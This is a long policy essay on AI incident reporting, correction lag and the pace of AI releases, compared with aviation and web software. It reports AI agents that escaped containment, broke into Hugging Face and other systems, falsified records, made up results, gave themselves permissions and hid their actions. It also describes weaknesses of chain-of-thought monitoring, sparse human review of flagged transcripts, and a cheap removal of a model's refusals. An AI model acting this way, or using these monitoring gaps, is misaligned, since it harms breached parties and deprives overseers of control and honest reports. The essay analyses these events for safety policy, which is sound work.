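| US aviation | Any accident, and listed incidents such as a flight-control failure | Immediately, with a written report within 10 days of an accident |

The EU's AI Act is binding, and developers can show that they comply with it by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that follow the code also send updates on an incident at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

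Reporting rules for AI differ from aviation's more in which events they cover than in their deadlines. An airline has to report a flight-control failure even if everyone lands safely, but most AI reporting requirements apply only when there is serious harm. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so probably only the clause about deception could have applied. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents did falsify records, but whether the incident met the other conditions is open to dispute. AI laws therefore leave out many precursors, the events from which aviation investigators now learn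 most.

A reporting deadline also does not shorten the time a company takes to notice an incident. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal that an Australian government agency used. OpenAI learned of this in August. According to Johnson, Australia's prime minister said the company did not tell him until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox. A five-day limit like the one in the EU code would have cut at least five days from the wait, but it would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI knew about the break-in.

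LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws in California, New York and Illinois require reports but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence a developer must keep, though Illinois does require an independent audit every year. Aircraft operators, by contrast, have to preserve wreckage and records for the NTSB. When OpenAI's staff rebuilt the shared service in July, they erased the agents' messages. They had a good reason to rebuild it, but an investigator would have wanted a copy first.

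### Models that never leave the company

A model that a company uses only internally may escape the EU's reporting duty. The duty applies to "providers", which the AI Act defines as those who develop a model and place it on the market. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before that point. Its preamble adds that the rules for models should not apply to purely internal uses, unless these are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights.

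This exemption has limits. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model and later versions from the same large initial training run as one model, so the reporting duty might cover an internal version of a model already on sale. Also, some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI sells. Still, a company could reasonably claim that it had no duty to report an incident involving only a new, unreleased model, even if that model was its most capable.

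California's law is stricter here. Its definition of an incident applies whether or not the developer has released the model, and large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Arnold wants federal rules that go further. In a statement published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026), Arnold said voluntary reports are insufficient and called for mandatory reporting and better information about how companies use their models internally.

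### Databases without investigators

Public databases already record AI failures, but few entries explain what went wrong inside the system. The AI Incident Database, which its founders modelled on aviation's records, collects news reports. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 of its incidents in *From Incidents to Insights*. They accept that the database falls short of its original purpose because journalists rarely learn the technical details, but they found it more useful for studying how companies and lawmakers respond to failures.

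The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor with the same weakness. Its entry *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) is an AI-generated summary of press coverage of OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Readers can learn from it that the agents escaped, but not why. A database that relies on newspapers will also repeat any mistakes they make about the cause.

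Better evidence comes from a report METR published in May 2026, two months before the break-in. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information for the report. According to The Decoder, it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Agents had escaped from sandboxes, given themselves extra permissions, made up results and tried to hide what they had done. The count depends on what the companies noticed and chose to share, so it can't be read as a rate. But the report does show that there have been a number of precursors and that developers will share details of them with an outsider.

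In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied nine reporting systems in other dangerous industries. They list seven design choices, including who reports, whether they stay anonymous and what happens after a report. The public AI databases include little follow-up, and nobody has the job of taking an entry, finding the cause and warning other developers.

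Companies sometimes do this informally. According to Freedman and Hadfield, OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records, where it found its three break-ins, which had gone unnoticed for months. This happened without any law requiring it. If the first company says nothing, similar faults at other companies can remain hidden.

### Reporting without punishment

Some proposals for AI borrow parts of aviation's non-punitive reporting, under which pilots can normally admit honest mistakes without a penalty. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) suggested a voluntary national hub where companies and whistleblowers could report AI failures. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, would require developers to report incidents but let them file an incomplete account first and add to it later. Moran's office says this is meant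 to encourage good-faith reporting.

Individual employees would be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. A pilot fears losing a licence, which the regulator controls, so the regulator can offer something valuable in exchange for a report. An AI researcher has no licence to lose and is more likely to fear losing a job. Removing names from reports also protects them less when only a few companies build the most advanced models and perhaps a dozen people know about an incident.

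The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models harm others without anyone intending it. That would give developers a strong incentive to prevent such harm, but also to write down less about it. The ban on using the NTSB's conclusions in lawsuits for damages reduces this conflict in aviation, and an AI investigator would probably need a similar rule.

The most prominent test so far of how an AI company treats employees who talk to outside investigators ended in three firings and a dispute over the reasons. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute that finding and accuse OpenAI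 of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The Associated Press gave both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is more accurate. A company needs to control who sees its secrets, and even aviation's protection for people who report mistakes does not cover every kind of misconduct. But employees decide whether to report a problem based on what they think will happen to them. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

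Clearer rules about whom employees may talk to would help. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who warn California's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a serious danger. It does not list private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who takes a concern to an evaluator may have less protection than one who takes it to the attorney general, even though evaluators are the most likely to understand the concern.

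## Release speed, cost of failure and reversal compared

Investigators and reporting rules help people find the cause of a failure. The harm it does in the meantime depends on how soon somebody can stop it, and some of that harm is permanent. The table lists the main cases from aviation, software and AI.

| Case | Release interval | Detection lag | Correction lag | Cost | What people reversed | What they could not reverse |
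|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, 1954 | 6 years to the Comet 4 | 5½ months | 3 months to final grounding; 4.7 years to a sound Comet | 56 deaths | Nothing, but BOAC and the minister grounded the fleet | The deaths |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Many years | 10 days | 4½ months to US grounding; 2 years to new software | 346 deaths | Nothing, but regulators grounded the fleet | The deaths |
| A320, 2025 | Unknown | 4 weeks | 32 days | 22 minor injuries | The software version | Injuries and cancelled flights |
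| Knight Capital, 2012 | Unknown | About 1½ hours from the first e-mail | 2¼ hours, including 45 minutes of trading | Over $460 million | The new code, which made things worse | 4 million trades |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | About a month for this type of update | Under 78 minutes | 78 minutes to withdrawal; 11 days to recovery | 8.5 million crashed computers | The update | Cancelled flights and other disruption |
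| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 5 minutes for the data file | Just over 2 hours | 5½ hours | Many websites unavailable | The data file | Lost service |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | About 10 weeks | 2 days | 4 days | Flattery that may have harmed some users | The update, but not the milder flattery before it | Conversations people had already had |
| Claude faults, 2025 | Weeks at most | 4 weeks | 44 days | Worse answers, for up to 16% of one model's requests | Most of the faulty changes | Answers people had already used |
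| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Never released | 69 days | 78 days | 41 servers breached | Access to the model and to stolen credentials | Copying of private code and data |

Some of these figures depend on what counts as the first sign. GPT-4o's release interval is an average, based on Willison's note in May 2025 that the model had received five major updates since its launch a year earlier. The cases are also a biased sample, because faults caught early rarely get long public reports.

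The Comet's correction lag is shorter than its detection lag because the minister grounded the aircraft before anybody knew what was wrong with it.

### What each loop depended on

Most of the successful corrections also came before anyone had fully explained the failure. Airlines went back to the A320's earlier software while the cause was still uncertain, and OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update with only an early idea of why training had gone wrong. They could do this because they had an acceptable earlier version and knew roughly where the fault was. Cloudflare's engineers, by contrast, needed two hours to work out which file to restore.

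Aviation investigators had months to explain a failure because few new designs appeared in that time. Engineers needed 165 days to find the Comet's fault. If a new jet airliner design had entered service every month, five would have been carrying passengers by then, perhaps with the same weakness. Authorities could also ground a whole fleet, and even a terrible crash did limited damage.

Facebook released thousands of changes a week, so it had frequent failures, but most did little harm, set off an alarm within minutes and ended when engineers removed a change. If each critical failure had killed 150 people, no government would have let Facebook release software this way. New aircraft designs were rare, which made up for how harmful aviation's failures were and how long they took to explain, while web companies could undo their frequent failures quickly and easily. A technology released as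 often as web software, with failures as harmful as aviation's, would have neither protection.

AI belongs partly to each group, because obvious faults in a product can be corrected quickly while faults that develop over long conversations are corrected slowly. OpenAI corrected its April 2025 update in four days. With a release interval of ten weeks, that gives about 0.06 successors per correction, which is better than the 0.1 for a quick repair at a web company. But after users sent worrying e-mails in March 2025, OpenAI took about five months to make its main correction, which gives about two successors per correction.

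### How the loops failed

In many of the worst cases, somebody saw a warning sign and did not understand it. De Havilland's engineers saw a cabin crack at a window corner, Knight's staff received 97 e-mails, and a team at OpenAI noticed agents on the internet in late May. These people are easy to judge too harshly, because people also receive many warnings that turn out to mean nothing. Often, the people who saw the sign were also not the ones who could act on it, as with the Lion Air crew who survived the MAX's fault the day before the first crash.

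A partial repair can be dangerous because it can lead people to resume operations too soon. Comets flew for 16 days after their modifications before another one crashed. The time to the next crash was 123 days for the MAX after the FAA's first directive, and almost 21 months for the DC-10 after a cargo door blew off over Ontario. OpenAI's rebuilt software service kept its agents off the internet for 47 hours.

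When failures are rare, a run of safe days is weak evidence that a repair works. The MAX fleet made about 200,000 flights between its two crashes. To be 95% confident that the risk had fallen below one crash in 200,000 flights, the FAA would have needed about 600,000 flights without a crash, which would have taken 13 months at the same pace.

Some effects also outlast a complete rollback. Knight still owned the shares it had bought after it stopped trading, and CrowdStrike's customers still had computers that would not start after the company withdrew its update. How much an AI developer can undo depends first on whether it still controls every copy of the model.

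### Replacing a hosted model

Many people use hosted models, which run on servers the developer controls. If the developer has an acceptable substitute, it can replace a hosted model for everybody within hours, much as a web company replaces a program.

An AI company can also withdraw a model completely. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, but thought the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor security flaws that other public models could also find. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, according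 to Schenck's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (2026), so if the order was a mistake, its effect on Fable 5 was reversed after 19 days.

Withdrawing a model is not always simple. Users may resist losing it, as they did with GPT-4o, and a company can lose track of its copies, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in.

### What agents leave behind

Shutting down a model does not undo what its agents have done. After the break-in, staff could cancel stolen credentials, but they could not be sure of removing every copy of stolen information. OpenAI found that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, where others could have downloaded it. The agents also got into systems belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and a user's account at another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI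 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Each victim has to work out what the agents saw and changed.

Methods can spread in the same way. OpenAI's long-running model posted results on GitHub against instructions, and they revealed a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI reports that Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, found the post while another company was testing Opus on the same benchmark. Opus used the method in its own entry and credited the source. Withdrawing the post did not prevent this. A method for attacking computers could spread by the same route.

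### Weights that people have already downloaded

Some developers publish a model's weights, which lets anyone copy and run the model. The developers can later release a better version, but they cannot delete the old one from other people's computers.

In December 2023 David Thiel, a researcher at Stanford University, reported that a dataset used to train image generators contained images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the organisation behind the dataset, later released a cleaned version. This could not change models already trained on the old one, so Thiel called for developers to withdraw "tainted models" that could still produce such images. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, from Hugging Face in August 2024. Runway called this a planned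 retirement of research models that nobody was actively maintaining.

By then people had been copying the model for about two years, and some uploaded it again. One archival copy, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, was still online in July 2026, and another, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, was still online in August. If correction means removing the model from use everywhere, the lag had passed two and a half years and may never end, because Hugging Face could delete the copies on its own site but not those on private computers.

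Meta lost control of its language model LLaMA much faster, without deciding to publish it openly. On 24 February 2023 the company offered LLaMA to approved researchers. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that a week later a link to the whole model appeared on the message board 4chan, and users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. Meta asked the sites to remove them. GitHub (2023) applied one notice from Meta that March to a network of 403 software projects. But the 4chan link used BitTorrent, a system in which people download files from one another's computers, so no single company could stop the copying. In June two US senators complained that LLaMA was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

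Announcing a withdrawal can lead people to make more copies. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, said it would remove those that imitated real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes a group with hundreds of members who saved the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, some with software that moved them in batches. Airlines want to comply with an airworthiness directive because they do not want their aircraft to crash, whereas people who want a harmful model have a reason to save it before it disappears.

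### Removing a model from a company's systems

A business can stop using a downloaded model by deleting its copy, but replacing the model may take a while. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models with downloadable weights. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes a warning that removal would take several years and cost billions. In the report's foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the chairs give those figures for removing earlier telephone-network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. They write that replacing AI models "can take months of work".

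The delivery company DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had an incentive to make switching sound easy, since lawmakers were questioning its choice of models. Still, six months is plausible for a deeply embedded model. Airlines could correct nearly all their A320s in three days because the earlier software already worked with the rest of the aircraft. A different AI model may give different answers, so a company has to retest whatever depends on it.

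Finding out which products use a faulty model can be harder than replacing it. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from China's Moonshot AI. According to IANS, the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. The committee chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind each product. This would help customers trace a faulty model, somewhat as aircraft registers help regulators trace a faulty part, but only if suppliers keep the lists honestly.

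People can also remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog post about the House report, describes how testers spent an estimated $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of Chinese company Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

### The case for downloadable weights

In July 2026, 235 companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon, signed an open letter supporting downloadable model weights. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes their argument that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". If the weights are public, many researchers can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Relying on a few closed models also creates single points of failure.

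Decent evidence supports the first argument. Bot Mutiny notes that independent researchers found some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. METR, by contrast, could not run the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

Users of downloadable weights can also keep a version they have tested and return to it without the developer's permission if a new one has a fault. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one model handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Alibaba cannot change or withdraw those copies overnight, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 with almost no warning.

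Downloadable weights therefore help people detect and explain faults, but make corrections harder to spread. This may be a good trade when a fault mainly hurts the model's own users, as when it writes insecure code, because they have a reason to update. It is a bad trade when the fault endangers other people, since someone who wants to attack a hospital's computers will not install a safer model.

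Anthropic's reply to the letter focused on this second kind of danger. According to Willison, Amodei warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks but said the company had never advocated a ban on downloadable weights. Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to businesses that run their own models and Anthropic sells access to hosted ones.

A developer could host a model first and publish its weights only after several months of use had revealed no serious danger. Only the last stage of this staged release would be irreversible. Staging a release would not stop other developers from publishing similar models sooner. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that in September 2026 an American AI developer judged that Zhipu's newest downloadable model could build cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had seemed too dangerous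 for general release.

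## Whether correction can keep pace as AI speeds up AI research

Dario Amodei predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. AI is also speeding up AI research. If developers released new models ten times as often but took as long as before to correct each fault, ten times as many new models would come out while they were still correcting an old one.

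### How much faster AI research has become

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic put the third-quarter figure at over 45 times in a securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

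These figures exaggerate the speed-up. If a researcher spends half the day writing code, making that work eight times faster makes the whole job only 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would only double the pace. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, also argues that work other than coding can hold back research, though some of his colleagues disagree. Anthropic accepts that the eightfold figure is almost certainly too high. When it polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI, which the company also thought was somewhat high. In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

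METR assessed how much AI research and development had sped up at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, which fits Anthropic's own estimate fairly well. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

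Progress had already accelerated before AI wrote much of the code. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best scores on its index of AI capabilities began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's doubling is relative to a period mostly after April 2024, so it seems to be a further acceleration.

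People still direct Anthropic's AI research and development. Claude "led" 26% of it in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It did none of the work entirely by itself. To calculate the figure, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. The figure could easily be too high or too low if a model misjudges its own contribution.

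OpenAI's account is similar. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as three days of research output, but OpenAI measured how long agents ran, which may differ greatly from what they achieved. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI said it had nevertheless reached its goal of an automated "research intern", and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

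### An illustration with the Hugging Face inquiry

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after the model fell short in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, about 75 days after GPT-6.

In the Hugging Face case, the reports were published on 26 August, 92 days after the agents first accessed the internet on 26 May. A developer that takes 92 days to explain a failure and releases a model every 75 days will release about one successor before it publishes the explanation. If it releases models four times as often, or about every 19 days, and inquiries still take 92 days, it will release about five. This is only an illustration, because the 75-day interval comes from one pair of release dates, which is a poor guide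 to the future. Some people at OpenAI expect an even faster pace. Micah Carroll, a researcher there, wrote in July that at the current pace there would be significantly more dangerous models "every couple of weeks". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes Carroll's worry that efforts to reduce the risks may not keep up.

Counting releases can also understate the problem. It misses the main model in the Hugging Face break-in, which was never released. A company whose research moves twice as fast may also keep the same release dates but make each model twice as big an advance on the last. The number of successors per correction would then stay the same, but lessons from the old model would be less likely to apply to the new one.

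In the illustration, the number of successors released per explanation depends on how much releases speed up relative to inquiries. If both became four times faster, there would still be only about one successor per explanation. Whether correction can keep pace therefore depends largely on how much AI can speed up the discovery and repair of its own faults.

### AI as a repairer

AI already does some kinds of repair very quickly. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little information, and in about two hours it found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken a person two or three days. In April 2026 Claude also made over 800 corrections that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person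 four years.

Automated review can also catch some faults before release. Anthropic estimated that if Claude had reviewed every change to its code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website, claude.ai. That would be a substantial improvement, but it would still miss most of the bugs, and AI is also increasing the number of changes. AI-written code has already coincided with more incidents at many software companies.

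It is easy to tell when a training job has crashed and when it has been fixed. Faults in a model's behaviour are harder to judge, but AI agents have done well on some of those too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026), agents worked as safety researchers at Anthropic. They reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small models with downloadable weights, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

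In an earlier Anthropic experiment, AI agents studied whether a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the strong model's performance under weak supervision and its performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

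Both experiments are good evidence that AI can shorten the repair stage once people know what to measure. If OpenAI had been measuring sycophancy in April 2025, agents like these might have reduced it within days. But they would not have helped much while flattery counted as an improvement in OpenAI's user trial. In the Hugging Face case, too, 55 of the 92 days passed before OpenAI recognised what was happening.

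### Judging which repair to trust

If agents can propose hundreds of repairs, somebody has to choose among them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs a score of 60% is only just distinguishable from luck. In a rerun that November, two newer models scored close to chance, and Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reports the result for a third. On this test, newer models have not shown better judgement, although they are much better at mathematics and programming.

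Anthropic has somewhat more encouraging evidence from its own researchers' work. It asked models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Another Claude model, which could see how the work had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judging model rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. A model like this may give a useful second opinion to a researcher who is stuck, but it would be a bad replacement for a researcher whose work is going well.

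In software security, AI has sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them. In its first weeks, Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, and Anthropic says the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to patching them. The security firm VulnCheck later reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% were therefore marked as fixed. The true share may be higher, since maintainers can fix a flaw without anyone updating the list, but closing the gap would take a great many unrecorded fixes.

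### What stays slow

Thinking faster does little to shorten some delays. A trial that looks for harm from months of conversation has to run for months. Anthropic likewise argues that greater intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use until those decades have passed. Researchers might find early signs that predict later harm, but they would first have to follow enough people for long enough to know which signs are reliable.

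Human attention is also limited. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week, and about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, reach a human reviewer. If the agents did four times as much work, flags rose in proportion, and people still read 50 transcripts, the share would fall to one in 8,000. Anthropic could hire more reviewers or rely more on software to choose the right 50. It has already found that human code review has become a bottleneck as Claude writes more code.

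Detection may become harder as models improve. OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. It tries not to reward or punish what a model writes there, so that training gives the model no reason to hide its intentions. But in *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist warns that this method is becoming less reliable (Pachocki, 2026). Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, which OpenAI does have to supervise in training. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can solve harder problems without writing their reasoning down. Pachocki hopes to improve the method and combine it with monitors that read a model's internal activity.

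The METR study *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Developers may therefore know less about each new model when they release it, and they also have less time to find out.

Institutions and laws change even more slowly. Cloudflare needed about five months to correct the weakness behind its outages, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it. The table shows how many new models would come out during each delay.

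| Delay | Days | New models, one every 75 days | New models, one every 19 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face inquiry, from first internet access to the reports | 92 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| The same inquiry if OpenAI had recognised the problem in one day | 38 | 0.5 | 2 |
| OpenAI's main correction for harm in long conversations | About 150 | 2 | 8 |
| SAFE AI Act, from passage to most duties | About 550 | 7 | 29 |

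Faster recognition would help greatly, as the second row shows. It would also let a company stop a dangerous model before anyone had explained the fault, much as airlines stopped using the A320's faulty software. But stopping a model gives people time to learn only if the developer does not replace it with another that may have the same fault. If the slow stages cannot become much faster, developers can keep successors per correction low only by lengthening the release interval.

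### Proposals to set the pace

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated research could make AI advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace of AI progress. They did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei and Pachocki signed the statement, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

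The signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, according to an early count that Mowshowitz quotes. They included many of the people in charge. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought the statement played down the risk of human extinction. He also doubts that oversight or security measures could restrain AI that was rapidly improving itself. If he is right, learning from such an AI's failures would not work at any pace humans could manage.

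Pachocki went further in September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The essay "An Alien Mind" argues that no company understands alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are mandatory safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Pachocki thinks the best argument for speed is that people will need powerful, well-aligned AI to defend against dangerous AI. Kahn calls this circular because it proposes countering the danger with more of what causes it. The argument still has some force if other developers will build dangerous models anyway. It is a much weaker reason for OpenAI to release a model before the company can monitor it, because a model that people cannot monitor may itself become dangerous.

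### Where to set a limit

In November Pachocki proposed a way to measure the pace. A language model learns to predict text during pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Its "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to meet a set milestone.

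Like Google's error budgets, this would require a company to decide in advance what has to happen before it can move on. It would also tie the pace of development to the learning loop, so companies could move quickly if monitoring improved quickly.

Loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have prevented little of that progress.

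Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss figures on 4 December and agreed that the measure is useful but not sufficient. Lorica reports that Anthropic worries companies would respond to such a limit by relying more on reinforcement learning. The Hugging Face case suggests that this would be a bad trade, since that kind of training had rewarded the agents for getting around restrictions. Companies could also look for better training methods while they waited for permission, then advance quickly once they had it.

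Another option is to limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which work such a limit should cover. They would rather include some harmless work than leave a loophole, because companies will have a reason to relabel whatever work they can as exempt.

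OpenAI's records show how easily a company can move computing power from one model to another. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure systems. Over the following week, the computing power it used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Use for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. The restriction may still have made the riskiest work safer, but it barely reduced the total amount of reinforcement learning.

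### Competition and China

A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* also notes the money at stake, since roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Countries face the same problem. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "the Chinese won't pause" and argued that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters".

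Bessent's objection is serious against a long pause by the United States alone, but weak against the July statement, which calls for tools that would let several countries slow down together. Those tools will be hard to build. Anthropic says it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too, but warns that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Countries would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Arms-control treaties took decades to develop the necessary inspections and trust, so an agreement to give slow institutions more time could itself take a long time to establish.

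There are also reasons to doubt how much the companies want binding limits. According to Axios, New York state legislator Alex Bores wrote on X that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, accused both companies of racing towards self-improving AI.

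Still, a company can slow down alone for a short time without falling far behind. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at a time of intense competition. Zhipu's downloadable model took about five months to match Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks. If that gap is a fair measure of the American lead, a delay of a few weeks would use up little of it, but studying harms that take months to develop could use up most of it.

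## Whether AI failures will be visible and survivable

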